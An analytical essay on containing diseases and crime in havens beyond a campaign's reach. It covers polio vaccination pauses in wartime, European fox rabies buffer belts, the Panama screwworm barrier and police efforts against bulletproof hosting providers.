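Pakistan's improvement is real but smaller than it seemed. The country had seven cases by 19 October, according to Geo News' *Karachi reports polio case as Pakistan's 2026 tally hits seven* (2026), and five more by 4 December. Ten of the 12 were in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. The previous year's fall may also overstate progress, because cases dropped by more than half in 2025 while positive environmental samples rose slightly. Pakistan has added sampling sites over the years, so the samples exaggerate the long-term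 increase, but they show that the virus was still widespread.

### Returning refugees or missed children?

The Afghan authorities mainly blame the return of refugees from Pakistan, which began expelling Afghans in large numbers in late 2023. Some of the refugees' children may have brought the virus, and many arrived in places where they were on no vaccination team's list. An adviser in Kabul told VOA that children in returnee, displaced and nomadic families are more likely to miss vaccination. Laboratories found evidence of cross-border transmission as recently as the first quarter of 2026.

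But the return of families from Pakistan does not easily explain why cases doubled in Afghanistan while they were falling in Pakistan. Many of the new cases were also in the south, which had its own continuous transmission. Six of the seven cases Xinhua reported on 23 September were in Kandahar and Helmand, and GPEI's advisers found that the virus was spreading from the south to other parts of the country.

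The other explanation is that the halt to home visits left too many children unprotected. VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) supports this by comparing the 42 cases with the two in 2022 and six in 2023, before the halt. The comparison leaves out 2024, when the Associated Press reported 18 Afghan cases by mid-September, so the increase had started before the nationwide halt. Cases then fell slightly in 2025, the first full year without home visits.

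This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Sixteen of the 18 cases were in the south, where home visits were already restricted. A halt should also take about a year or two to lead to a large outbreak, because most older children are still immune from earlier campaigns. More than a million Afghan children are born each year, and the virus can spread more easily as campaigns miss more of them.

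Missed children therefore seem the more important cause. Returning families may have brought the virus in more often, but this would have caused only a few short chains of infection if enough Afghan children had been immune. Genetic sequencing could show how many of the new cases came from virus recently imported from Pakistan.

The Afghan government can do little about Pakistan's expulsions, but it could let vaccinators back into homes. When its national campaign began on 2 November 2026, it had not said whether it would.

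## Negotiating entry: ceasefires and days of tranquillity

Negotiators have sometimes persuaded both sides in a war to stop fighting long enough for health workers to pass. UNICEF calls such a pause a day of tranquillity. The idea behind it dates from 1983, when Nils Thedin of UNICEF's Swedish committee proposed that warring parties treat children as a neutral zone, according to UNICEF USA's *Negotiating Ceasefires to Save Children's Lives*.

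### Arranging a pause

Someone both sides will listen to has to carry the proposal. In El Salvador this was the Catholic Church, and in Sudan it was a former American president. UN agencies must respect the authority of the recognised government, which makes dealing with rebels awkward, so they often work through charities. In Sudan's latest civil war, for example, UNICEF supports vaccination in government areas, and Save the Children supports it in remote areas controlled by the rebel Rapid Support Forces (Sabahelzain, Agha and colleagues, 2025, *Polio vaccination campaigns in conflicts*).

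A pause in fighting doesn't always need a formal agreement. In Lebanon in 1987, UNICEF began about six months before the campaign by telling the government its plans, then the groups that held territory and the foreign forces. It also told the press about these meetings. This public record could put pressure on groups that had signed nothing, according to *Breathing Space*, The Communication Initiative's summary of a University of Edinburgh study.

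Each side usually agrees only not to attack in certain places on certain days and to let families and health workers through. Each side may also want a promise that the other won't use the pause to bring in weapons or troops. The number of pauses depends on the health measure. The response to Gaza's polio outbreak required two rounds of vaccination several weeks apart, so negotiators needed the fighting to stop twice in every district.

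Monitoring is often informal and relies on health workers, priests and journalists to notice if shooting starts. After a campaign, surveyors may ask parents whether their children received the vaccine, but this measures coverage rather than whether the two sides kept their promises.

### El Salvador: three Sundays a year

El Salvador's government fought the FMLN, a left-wing guerrilla movement, from 1980 to 1992. In July 1984 James Grant, the head of UNICEF, suggested to President José Napoleón Duarte that both sides might briefly stop fighting for the sake of children's health. Several months of negotiation followed, described in documents that Aust and Goens collected in *Facilitating safe access to immunizations for children in El Salvador*. A bishop who took part recalled that each side at first thought the pause would help the other. The guerrillas' representatives received a thorough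 briefing on the vaccines and passed it to their field commanders, who decided whether to accept. The archbishop then assured Duarte that the guerrillas would hold their fire, and Duarte ordered his troops to do the same.

The fighting stopped on three Sundays in 1985: 3 February, 3 March and 21 April. Health workers vaccinated 217,000 children under five on the first day, 265,000 on the second and 241,000 on the third. The target was about 400,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985), so they reached between 54% and 66% of it each day. Some accounts give a total of 720,000 children vaccinated, but this is roughly the sum of the three daily figures and probably counts many children more than once.

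Guerrillas were among the roughly 20,000 people who gave the vaccinations. The pauses continued on three Sundays a year until 1991, and child immunisation coverage rose from 3% to around 80%, according to The Communication Initiative's summary. The pauses may not account for all of that increase. The war continued between them, but they let the campaign return often enough to reach children it had missed and those born since.

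### Sudan: a ceasefire for Guinea worm

Guinea worm is a parasite that people swallow in pond water. About a year later the adult worm, up to 80 centimetres long, emerges through the skin. If the patient enters the water, the worm releases larvae. Sudan reported 53,271 cases in 1994, a third of the world's total. Many infected villages were in the south, where the government had been fighting the Sudan People's Liberation Army for 12 years.

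Jimmy Carter's organisation, the Carter Center, was leading the eradication campaign and also mediating between the two sides. President Omar al-Bashir was reluctant to agree to a truce because he would lose a military advantage, according to Pavey, a former intern at the centre. The rebel leader, John Garang, agreed first. Bashir followed on 27 March 1995, on condition that nobody used the truce to build up forces. The truce was meant to last two months, but the parties extended it to almost six.

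A month into the truce, health officials from both sides met in the southern city of Juba and exchanged maps of infected villages. By 13 June teams had visited 2,028 villages, according to CDC's *Implementation of Health Initiatives During a Cease-Fire* (1995). They found Guinea worm in at least 651 villages where nobody had recorded it before, which added more than 80% to the previous year's list of 780. The teams had also handed out 87,703 cloth filters for drinking water and given polio vaccine to at least 30,865 children. Carter later put the totals for the truce at 200,000 filters and an estimated 100,000 children immunised against various diseases.

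The fighting then resumed, and the two sides signed a full peace agreement only in January 2005.

### Gaza: nine hours a day, one zone at a time

In July 2024, laboratories confirmed type 2 vaccine-derived poliovirus in Gaza's sewage. In August, polio paralysed a 10-month-old, the first such case in the territory in more than 25 years. WHO and UNICEF asked for pauses in the fighting to give over 640,000 children under ten two doses of vaccine each.

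*Pragmatically Approaching a Vaccination Ceasefire for Polio in Gaza*, by Wise, Badanjak and Russell, argued that violations of the laws of war had destroyed the necessary trust and made even a limited health ceasefire hard to imagine. Yet on 29 August WHO announced a preliminary agreement with Israel and Hamas. WHO's local office had negotiated with COGAT, the Israeli body that deals with civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories, while UN officials and other intermediaries spoke to Hamas.

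The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, also pressed Israel to agree. Sabahelzain and colleagues think his pressure was probably decisive, though they had to piece together what happened because nobody has published a record of the talks. Israel also had its own interest in agreeing. At least 175,000 Israeli children were reportedly unvaccinated, and the army was offering polio vaccine to soldiers returning from Gaza.

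The pauses ran from 6 am to 3 pm for three days in central Gaza, then in the south, then in the north. By 13 September the first round had reached 552,451 children, according to *Public health round-up*. The second round began on 14 October and went as planned in the centre and south. On 23 October the organisers postponed the northern phase because of heavy bombardment, mass displacement and the lack of an assured pause, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Second round of polio campaign in Gaza completed amid ongoing conflict* (2024). The area approved for a pause in the north had shrunk to Gaza City, according to TAG24's *WHO halts Gaza polio vaccinations due to Israel's "intense bombardment"* (2024).

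The northern phase resumed on 2 November, and the round ended three days later with 556,774 children vaccinated, or 94% of the target. Coverage in the north was 88%. *Navigating the poliovirus threat* (Saleh, Musleh and colleagues, 2025) places the missed children, fewer than 10,000 of them, in hard-to-reach areas such as Jabalia, Beit Lahiya and Beit Hanoun.

These percentages are less exact than they look. The organisers had lowered their target from 640,000 children to 591,714, and the second round reached only 87% of the original number. Official coverage in central Gaza was 103%, presumably because it was hard to know how many children lived there after so many families had fled. Still, reaching over half a million children twice during the war was a remarkable achievement.

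### Yemen and Somalia: when a pause is not enough

In northern Yemen, vaccinators faced official restrictions as well as fighting. The northern authorities had not allowed door-to-door vaccination in Sa'ada governorate for several years, according to *Polio outbreak response, Yemen*. Sa'ada became the centre of a type 1 vaccine-derived outbreak with 35 cases between 2019 and 2021. A type 2 outbreak followed, with 230 cases by the end of 2022, 197 of them in the north. Southern Yemen held three vaccination campaigns in the first half of 2022 and more in the next two years. *Optimizing preparedness and response for circulating vaccine derived poliovirus (cVDPV) outbreaks* credits these campaigns with halting the virus.

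In autumn 2018, the warring parties in Yemen observed days of tranquillity in Hudaydah and Ibb while health workers gave cholera vaccine to more than 306,000 people (UNICEF USA, 2018). But a pause in fighting does not lift a ban on home visits, a problem the polio campaign also faces with the Taliban.

Somalia has a similar problem. A ban on immunisation kept vaccinators out of some southern and central districts during an outbreak of wild polio that began in 2013, according to *Polio Outbreak Investigation and Response in The Horn of Africa*. The insurgent group Al-Shabaab was fighting the government in the region. Type 2 vaccine-derived virus circulated in Somalia from 2017, causing 39 known cases by March 2024 and spreading to Ethiopia and Kenya. The country had held 28 campaigns against it since January 2021.

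*Persistent Transmission of Circulating Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus* gives a rough idea of why some Somali children went unvaccinated. Among 1,921 children with paralysis from causes other than polio, 231 had never received a dose of oral polio vaccine, and 60% of those 231 lived in inaccessible districts. More campaigns elsewhere in the country could not reach them. But the other 40% lived in districts that teams could enter, so access was not the only problem.

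Vaccination can succeed amid active fighting, as it did in Syria. A type 2 outbreak in 2017 caused 74 cases, nearly all in the eastern governorate of Deir ez-Zor. Three rounds of vaccine with about 80% coverage helped to end the outbreak within four months of its discovery, according to *Polio vaccination activities in conflict-affected areas*. Syria's teams had an easier task than Somalia's because vaccination coverage had been good before the war and, after earlier campaigns, most of the children still unprotected were under two.

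### When both sides will keep their word

Armed groups often want people to see them as a government. Marton and Ntaka (2025), in *Rebel Cooperation with Vaccination Drives in Sub-Saharan Africa*, list 24 cases since 1967 in which insurgents helped with vaccination or other health services, 13 of them in Africa. At least 11 of the African cases involved movements that wanted to secede, liberate a country or reform it. Marton and Ntaka conclude that a group's aims and discipline may matter much more than whether it stays in one place. But their list leaves out groups that refused, so it can't show how much these traits raise the odds of cooperation.

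Cooperation also gives a group's supporters health care and its fighters a rest. In Sierra Leone, the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel army with a terrible reputation, lent bicycles to vaccination teams and filled in trenches to let them through. Its interim leader, Issa Sesay, gave a child polio drops himself, which was also good publicity.

A group must weigh these gains against the risk that a vaccinator is a spy, which is hard to dismiss after the CIA's scheme in Abbottabad. A government may fear, as Bashir did, that rebels will use the pause to rearm.

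These gains and fears explain why a side might agree to a pause, but it also has to keep its word once the pause has started. A simple model helps here. Let m be the military gain from breaking the pause, v the value to that side of each later health round, and k the number of rounds left. Let s be the damage to its reputation if people learn that it broke the pause, and p the probability that they do. The side will keep its word if

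m < kv + ps.

Both sides must meet this condition. Short pauses in small areas keep m low, treating families on both sides raises v for each side, and witnesses raise p. In the last round k is zero, so only reputation restrains an attacker. This is a reason to plan more rounds in later years, as El Salvador did. In Gaza, the last phase was the one that was delayed, although the fighting in the north had probably raised m there as well.

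If a group thinks the vaccine is harmful, offering more rounds makes agreement less likely, so persuasion about the vaccine has to come first. Trust between the enemies is less essential than Wise and colleagues suggested, at least where an outside power can punish a refusal. The United States had that influence over Israel, but few outsiders have similar influence over Al-Shabaab.

### Do health pauses reduce later fighting?

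Duarte asked on the radio in 1985 why the war could not stop altogether if it could stop for a day. The bishop who helped negotiate the truces later said that children had "opened the road for peace". According to PBS, South Sudan's Guinea worm director likewise credited the 1995 ceasefire with a "significant peace dividend".

In the Edinburgh study, Wise and colleagues identified 74 ceasefires for vaccination or similar health needs between 1985 and 2018, most of them in Afghanistan, El Salvador and Sri Lanka. They found limited evidence that the ceasefires led to progress in peace talks. A few longer periods of calm followed, including in Sudan and Afghanistan, but El Salvador's war lasted seven years after the first truce and Sudan's lasted nearly ten.

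The evidence is too weak to rule out a modest effect. Nobody knows how these wars would have gone without the pauses, and there is no systematic data on whether the pauses built trust. But any bias is probably towards finding an effect, since enemies who can agree on a vaccination day may already be closer to peace than those who can't. A campaign should therefore justify a pause by the children it will protect. Promising peace as well could put off a commander who wants to keep fighting.

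### The objection that pauses help armed groups

Critics argue that working with whoever controls an area strengthens them. Arya (2007), quoted in the Edinburgh study, warns that aid agencies can prolong oppression by working through authoritarian rulers, and can prolong wars by showing solidarity with rebels. Marton and Ntaka cite a suggestion that Operation Lifeline Sudan, which delivered aid to both sides from 1989, contributed to the 1998 famine in Bahr el Ghazal because aid went to distribution points that the warring parties controlled.

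One reply is that the laws of war, as Chatham House points out, require fighters to let relief through whether or not there is a ceasefire. An agreement puts this duty into effect, so the agency isn't granting the group a favour. This doesn't fully answer the political complaint, because a rebel leader who gives polio drops in public still gains some standing. But an agency can sometimes avoid giving rebels even that. During Sudan's first civil war, WHO staff unofficially supplied smallpox vaccine to the Anyanya rebels and recorded it as lost stock.

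The military risk depends on what the campaign brings and how long it stays. Fighters can eat food aid or sell it, and they need clean water as much as civilians do. Sabahelzain and colleagues think this is one reason water and sanitation projects rarely lead to pauses in fighting. Polio drops for children are of no use to an army, and nine hours in one zone is too short for an army to rebuild. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long relief operation than against a few days of vaccination. Sudan's six-month ceasefire fell between the two, so Bashir's condition was reasonable.

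### Why Guinea worm needs more than a pause

Polio vaccine keeps protecting a child after the vaccination team leaves, so a few short pauses in fighting can stop an outbreak. Someone still has to watch for new cases and vaccinate children born later. Smallpox containment also worked through short visits, as in Ethiopia.

Guinea worm has no vaccine or drug treatment. Someone who swallowed larvae last week looks healthy but could contaminate a pond a year from now. If worms emerged evenly through the year, a team that stayed for two months would see a sixth of them, and one that stayed for six months would see half. To stop transmission, somebody has to be in the village all year to notice each worm and keep the patient out of the drinking water.

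The 1995 ceasefire helped because some of its benefits could outlast it. Filters remained in people's homes, and health workers trained about 1,265 more community volunteers, who could reach their own villages without crossing a front line. Pavey reports that southern communities kept up the preventive measures after the fighting resumed.

But this was not full surveillance. After the 2005 peace agreement, southern Sudan set up its own programme with thousands of volunteers and health staff, and in 2006 it recorded more than 20,000 cases, a 270% increase that *Dracunculiasis in South Sudan* (Fabiansen, Harboe and Christensen, 2010) attributes to earlier underreporting. With volunteers in place, the programme recorded only 1,188 cases in the first half of 2009. The work took time even in peace. *Jimmy Carter vs. guinea worm* (Fick, 2010) describes a village that was still 45 minutes' walk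 from the nearest town a vehicle could reach, where staff had come by motorcycle or truck to set up the volunteer network.

In 2025 there were only ten human cases of Guinea worm disease, in three countries, but about 700 animals were infected. *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)* lists unrest and insecurity among the remaining obstacles. Certification of eradication now requires three consecutive years without a worm emerging from a person or an animal anywhere in the world, so the campaign will need reliable observers in the remaining conflict areas for all three years.

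## Holding a boundary around a haven: fox rabies and screwworm

When a campaign cannot clear a haven, neighbouring countries can try to contain the target with a buffer zone, a belt of continuing treatment that keeps R below 1 along the boundary. European countries have dropped rabies vaccine for foxes along the eastern edge of the European Union for years. In Panama, sterile flies kept screwworm, a parasite of cattle, from returning to North America. Both belts have had serious breaches since 2020.

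### A vaccine that foxes eat

Rabies kills almost every animal or person that develops symptoms. The fox form appeared near Kaliningrad in 1935 and spread across Europe at 25 to 60 km a year, reaching France in 1968. Governments first tried to control it by killing foxes. *The elimination of fox rabies from Europe* (Freuling, Hampson and colleagues, 2013) reports that the killing came to be seen as counterproductive because it disrupted the foxes' social system and brought the survivors into contact more often.

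Experiments in the 1970s showed that foxes could be immunised by mouth. The bait is a brown block of about 30 grams that smells strongly of fish, according to the Finnish Food Authority's *Aerial distribution of rabies vaccine baits starting on south-eastern border* (2024). The block contains a foil capsule of live, weakened virus. When a fox bites through the capsule, the virus reaches the lining of the mouth and throat and produces immunity. Baits usually also contain tetracycline, an antibiotic that marks the teeth, so a laboratory can tell whether a dead fox had eaten one. Aircraft usually drop 20 to 25 baits per square kilometre every spring and autumn.

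Switzerland held the first field trial in 1978. Germany, France and Belgium followed, and the EU funded large programmes from 1989. The EU had 12,425 rabies cases in foxes alone in 1990 but only eight in all animals in 2018, according to Robardet, Bosnjak and colleagues (2019), in *Zero Endemic Cases of Wildlife Rabies (Classical Rabies Virus, RABV)*.

The last cases took a disproportionate effort to eliminate. Freuling and colleagues found that countries needed a median of 17 campaigns to cut cases by 90% and 28 to eliminate the disease, which is 14 years at two campaigns a year. Their model predicted 25 campaigns for a country that covered the whole infected area every time and 62 for one whose campaigns barely overlapped.

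### How wide the belt has to be

The width depends on how far infected foxes carry the virus and how many of the foxes they meet are immune. European programmes aim for at least 70% immunity, which corresponds to an R₀ of about 3.3 by the formula p_c = 1 − 1/R₀.

A narrow belt needs very high coverage. Suppose that each infection carries the virus 10 km straight across the belt. One infected fox at the outer edge then leads to an expected Rᵏ cases after k steps. If 75% of foxes are immune, R is about 0.83, and the expected number falls to 0.4 after 50 km and 0.06 after 150 km. If 85% are immune, R is 0.5, and the expected number falls to 0.03 after 50 km.

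Actual coverage is close to the threshold. Monitoring in 2018 found that 72% of the animals tested in the EU had eaten bait but only 49% had antibodies. If only 49% of foxes were immune, R would be 1.7 and rabies should have been spreading. It wasn't, so the tests probably missed some immune foxes or the true threshold is lower than 70%.

Countries have combined about 50 km of vaccination on their own side of the border with up to 100 km on the other. Robardet, Smreczak and colleagues (2023) consider a total of at least 150 km to have proved effective (*Two Sylvatic Rabies Re-Emergences in Central-Eastern Europe over the 2021–2022 Period*). Even if vaccination stopped, the virus would take two and a half to six years to cross that distance at the speed of the original epidemic.

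But the share of immune foxes falls quickly, because wild foxes live only one to three years. If baiting stopped for a year and unvaccinated young replaced half the foxes, that share would fall from 75% to about 38% and R would rise to 2.1. Young foxes also leave their parents' territory in autumn and can take the virus with them.

No buffer zone of practical width can stop an infected animal from being driven across it. In 2022 a stray dog and her three puppies were caught near Slovakia's border with Ukraine. The nearby shelters were full, so the mother was taken to one in Trenčín, in the west of the country, where she died of rabies.

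### Paying for vaccination next door

According to the WHO Rabies Bulletin (2011), the European Commission had concluded by 2011 that border areas could not stay free of rabies while infected animals kept crossing from neighbouring countries. The Commission therefore paid the full cost of buying and dropping bait in those countries, although member states had to pay at least a quarter of their own costs.

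| Belt | Area or baits | EU payment |
|---|---|---|
| Kaliningrad, from July 2009 | About 12,700 km² | €1.8 million over three years |
| Belarus, 2013 | About 1.6 million baits | Up to €1.555 million |
| Ukraine, 2013 | About 1.3 million baits | Up to €1.255 million |

The Kaliningrad payment comes from Commission slides published by the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH, 2019), and the area comes from Freuling and colleagues. The other payments are ceilings in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 30 November 2012 approving annual and multiannual programmes* (2012), which allowed an average of at most €0.95 per bait. The bait numbers are estimates based on the programmes spending the whole sum at that price. At 25 baits per square kilometre twice a year, the Ukrainian money would have paid for baiting about 26,000 km². Poland and Lithuania ran these programmes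 under agreements with their neighbours.

The countries inside the boundary have to keep vaccinating too. Lithuania has maintained a 50 km vaccination belt along the Belarusian border since 2018. It covers 20,400 km² with at least 25 baits per km², according to a presentation published by WOAH (2022).

Finland has been free of rabies since 1991, after ending an outbreak that wolves probably brought in. It still drops vaccine baits every autumn along the Russian border, in a zone about 40 km wide with a narrower strip along the coast. The Finnish Wildlife Agency's *Aerial distribution of rabies vaccine baits starts on south-eastern border* puts the annual total at 180,000 baits over about 10,000 km². A contract notice from the Finnish Food Authority (2022) for that yearly quantity had a total value of €534,240. Croatia has had no case since 2014 but is dropping nearly 2.7 million baits in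 2026, according to Dalmacija Danas' *Građanima upućeno važno upozorenje* (2026).

### The war in Ukraine

Ukraine could not carry out its fox vaccination in 2022 because of the war, according to Index's *Ukrajnából érkező veszett rókát lőttek le a határnál* (2022). Flying planes low along the border to drop bait had become almost impossible. That September, hunters in Hungary shot a rabid fox 5 km from Ukraine. It was Hungary's first case since 2017.

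| Country | Cases, 2021 | Cases, 2022 | Outbreaks, 2026 to 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 113 | 36 | 9 |
| Romania | 5 | 28 | 117 |
| Hungary | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Slovakia | 0 | 3 | None listed |

The 2026 figures are from the Czech veterinary administration, as reported in Centrum.cz's *Vzteklina zmizela z Čech díky ampulkám v liščích návnadách* (2026). These are counts of outbreaks, each of which can include more than one animal, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier columns.

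The war explains only some of this. Poland's 113 cases came before the 2022 invasion, and 109 of them were in Mazowieckie, in the centre of the country. They also involved a different genetic variant from the one that later crossed the eastern border. Romania missed both its vaccination campaigns in 2021 and another in spring 2022, which would have weakened its belt even in peacetime.

The war is a better explanation for the outbreaks in Hungary and Slovakia, which had kept vaccinating on their own side of the border. Robardet, Smreczak and colleagues (2026) found in *Rabies Reemergence, Central Europe, 2022–2024* that most cases in the four countries between January 2023 and September 2025 were within 50 km of Ukraine or Moldova. They also found a variant more typical of Russia, Kazakhstan and eastern Turkey in Poland and Romania in 2024, which suggests that rabies is still spreading in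 from the east.

Ukraine has been rebuilding its side of the belt. It vaccinated foxes in four regions in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 21 in 2025, but workers have to lay the bait by hand, which is less effective than dropping it from the air. Hungary doubled its bait density near the border. Hungary's cases rose to 16 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, then fell to two in 2025, according to Infostart's *Kis Vuk, nagy veszély* (2026). Either country's work could explain the fall. Romania has had no such recovery, and Moldova, where workers also lay bait by hand, had recorded 96 outbreaks in 2026 by late October, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *ANSA a început campania de vaccinare antirabică a vulpilor* (2026).

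### The screwworm barrier in Panama

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, mainly livestock and wildlife but sometimes people. The larvae eat living flesh and can kill the animal. There is no vaccine, so campaigns breed huge numbers of flies in factories, sterilise them with radiation and release them from aircraft. A female mates only once, so if her mate is sterile, none of her eggs hatch.

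Let s be the number of sterile males for each wild male. If females mate at random, only one in 1 + s finds a fertile mate. If the population would otherwise multiply by R₀ in each generation, it now multiplies by

R = R₀/(1 + s).

With R₀ = 5 and nine sterile males for each wild one, R is 0.5. The ratio of sterile to wild males, s, rises as the wild population shrinks, so the method, unlike fox vaccination, becomes more effective as eradication nears. But if the wild population triples while the factory's output stays the same, s falls to three, R rises to 1.25 and the fly population starts to grow.

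The campaign began in Florida in 1957 and moved to Texas in 1962, then through Mexico and Central America. Clearing Guatemala took about 115 million sterile flies a week at the peak, and Honduras up to 120 million, according to *An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns*. By the late 1990s the fly was gone as far south as the Darién Gap, the forest where Panama meets Colombia. A barrier across this narrow strip was much shorter than one along the US–Mexico border would have been.

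Holding the screwworm barrier required a permanent supply of sterile flies. After the eradication, the United States closed its other breeding plants, leaving only one, in Panama, for decades, according to WTOP's *Screwworm fly detected in Texas decades after cattle threat was largely eradicated* (2026). The closures saved money while the barrier held but left little spare capacity if it failed.

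In July 2023 Panama declared an emergency over a surge of infestations. The fly reached Costa Rica, Nicaragua, Honduras and Guatemala within about a year, according to *Of cattle and humans*, and southern Mexico by November 2024. Having only one plant probably helps explain why nobody could stop the fly after it got through, though not how it got through in the first place. One country had once needed over 100 million sterile flies a week, and now several countries needed them at once.

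The United States responded by blocking imports of young Mexican cattle, a trade of about 1.2 million animals a year (Craw, *Flesh-eating screwworm found in Texas, sparking fears for U.S. cattle*). It also spent $21 million converting a plant in Mexico and began building a $750 million one in Texas. On 3 June 2026 officials confirmed an infested calf in Zavala County, Texas. The agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, said there was no reason to think the fly would become established. After a sharp rise in the autumn, there were 128 confirmed cases across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona by 12 November (Kite, 2026, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations across Texas*).

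### Hold the belt or clear the land beyond it?

Kaliningrad is a good case for comparing the costs because it borders only Poland, Lithuania and the sea. Once it was free of rabies, foxes could bring the disease back only from those two countries.

Freuling and colleagues estimate that vaccination costs €18.41 per square kilometre per campaign, or €36.82 a year. They put Kaliningrad's land border at 437 km, so a 50 km belt along it would cover 21,850 km² and cost about €0.80 million a year to vaccinate. Vaccinating the 12,700 km² of infected land inside Kaliningrad would cost only €0.47 million a year. The EU's grant averaged €0.6 million, so the estimates are in the right range.

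At a discount rate of 3%, holding the belt forever would cost €26.8 million in present value. Clearing Kaliningrad would take about 14 years at the median pace, plus two more years of vaccination after the last case. If the neighbours kept the belt for all 16 years, the total would be €16.0 million. Even if clearance took 26 years, the longest in the study, the total would be €23.9 million. The EU paid for clearance, which had succeeded by 2019.

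With these assumptions, clearance is cheaper when the infected land is less than about 1.7 times the area of the belt. Clearing Ukraine is much harder to justify. Its programme covered up to 413,000 km² before 2011, so a belt 150 km wide would have to be nearly 1,700 km long for clearance to save money. Rabies could also return from Russia, so Ukraine would need a belt on its eastern side after clearance. Clearing a haven with another haven behind it only moves the boundary, but this can still be worthwhile if the new boundary is shorter, as it was in Panama.

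The comparison leaves out surveillance, the damage from a breach and the possibility that the host country will refuse entry. In its slides, the Commission called it ideal to clear a whole country or region, but EU rules were also an obstacle because they kept its veterinary fund from paying for vaccination away from the EU's borders.

### Signs that a belt is failing

Several of these signs can appear before the number of cases rises:

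- Fewer foxes have tetracycline in their teeth, especially young ones. Two of Hungary's four rabid animals in 2022 were young foxes without the mark. They had either missed the bait or come from a place that had none.
- Planes miss a campaign, or their GPS records show gaps between the lines of bait.
- Laboratories test fewer animals, so an absence of cases means less. Hungary's tests fell from 1,077 in 2019 to 779 in 2022.
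- Livestock fall ill before anyone finds a rabid fox. Four of Romania's five cases in 2021 were cattle, which suggests that infection in wild animals had gone unnoticed.
- Cases appear in districts that were clear the year before, or sequencing finds a variant from farther away.
- In a sterile-fly barrier, traps catch more wild flies for each sterile one.
- Governments cut budgets or close spare plants because there have been no recent cases. Freuling and colleagues found that early success against fox rabies often led to premature cuts, and that the disease frequently came back.

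## Removing servers from hosts that ignore takedown requests

Rabies and screwworm have to cross a boundary physically, so a belt of treated land can stop them, but a criminal can attack a hospital in any country from a rented server. Police therefore try to remove the server itself. Most hosting companies shut down a customer when police show them evidence of a crime, but "bulletproof" hosts ignore complaints and police requests. Their customers include ransomware gangs, which lock an organisation's files and demand payment, and people who run botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

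### How these hosts stay online

A bulletproof host usually keeps its machines in someone else's data centre. One physical server can run many virtual ones, each rented to a different customer.

Every server also needs an IP address so that other computers can find it. Regional registries give out blocks of addresses, and the one for Europe is RIPE NCC in Amsterdam. Registries also give each network a number, which the network uses when telling other networks which addresses it can deliver traffic to. Companies can lease or transfer address blocks without moving any servers, because only database entries change.

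Shell companies and resellers hide the owner. For example, the hosting company Stark Industries was registered in Britain but was mainly a brand that resellers used to rent out servers belonging to a related business, PQ Hosting, according to Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025). A complaint about such a server may have to pass through companies in several countries before it reaches anyone who can switch it off. Some hosts also act on a few complaints so they can claim to obey the law.

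From March 2026, Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host, sold an extra service to help customers evade police. It offered to respond to any police request by moving the customer's server to "another shell company not affiliated with Virtualine" and switching it back on, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals*.

Even a host run through shell companies needs an upstream provider, the larger network that connects it to the rest of the internet. Upstream providers are often ordinary businesses in countries that cooperate with the police, and they have more to lose than the host does.

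### What each measure reaches

| Measure | Whose help it needs | What it reaches | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The host's | One customer's server | Everything, if the host ignores it |
| Disconnection | The upstream provider's | Every machine that relies on that connection | The machines, their data and the option of another provider |
| Loss of the network number | The address registry's | The host's ability to announce its addresses | The machines and the option of a new number |
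| Domain seizure | The domain registry's | The name that visitors type | The servers and any other names |
| Raid | The police where the machines are | Hardware, data and customer records | Machines in other countries |
| Sanctions | Banks and suppliers in the countries imposing them | Money, travel and contracts | The machines, until suppliers stop serving them |

Seizing a domain is fairly easy when a cooperative company runs the registry. American Banker's *Feds seize website used in massive crypto scheme* describes a case in which the American registry Verisign appears to have complied fully with a court order. But a criminal can register another domain in minutes, and infected computers can contact a server by its IP address instead of a domain name.

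### McColo: disconnection without seizure

McColo was a hosting company in San Jose, California, whose customers controlled several of the largest spam botnets. In November 2008 Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the Washington Post, sent evidence about these customers to McColo's two main upstream providers, and both disconnected it. Worldwide spam fell by about two thirds almost overnight, although estimates ranged from half to three quarters.

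The hijacked computers that sent the spam were still infected, and most of their owners didn't know. A few days later, McColo briefly got back online through another provider, and one botnet's operators used those hours to move control of it to servers elsewhere. The computers in another botnet, Srizbi, were programmed to try a series of new domain names if they lost contact. For about two weeks, security researchers registered those names before the criminals could. They then stopped because of the cost, and the criminals registered the next ones.

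Spam was back at its old level by about the end of March 2009. If it recovered at a steady rate over those four and a half months, the disconnection prevented about six weeks' worth of normal spam. That was a good result for some phone calls and emails, but the disconnection removed very little permanently.

### Stark Industries: a year between sanctions and seizure

Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, set up the hosting company Stark Industries on 10 February 2022, two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Pro-Russian hackers soon used it for large denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails. In May 2025 the Council of the EU sanctioned the company and both brothers. Its *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/966* (2025) called Stark a "maildrop company" with servers all over the world.

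Stark's network was already changing hands. Recorded Future, an American company that tracks online threats, reconstructed the transfers from registry records.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10–13 April | Most of Stark's Russian address blocks move to UFO Hosting, a Moscow company registered in February |
| 8 May | Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty reports that the brothers are on a leaked sanctions list |
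| 13–16 May | A new Moldovan company, PQ Hosting Plus, takes over Stark's network number |
| 20 May | The EU imposes the sanctions |
| 29 May | PQ Hosting announces a new name, and addresses start moving to WorkTitans, a Dutch company |
| 24 June | WorkTitans has its own network number |

WorkTitans presented itself as a recruitment agency, and the page for searching its vacancies did not work. Recorded Future called the sanctions "largely ineffective".

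The Russian addresses had moved almost a month before the leak that is blamed in many accounts. The brothers may have had an earlier warning, or another reason to separate their Russian business.

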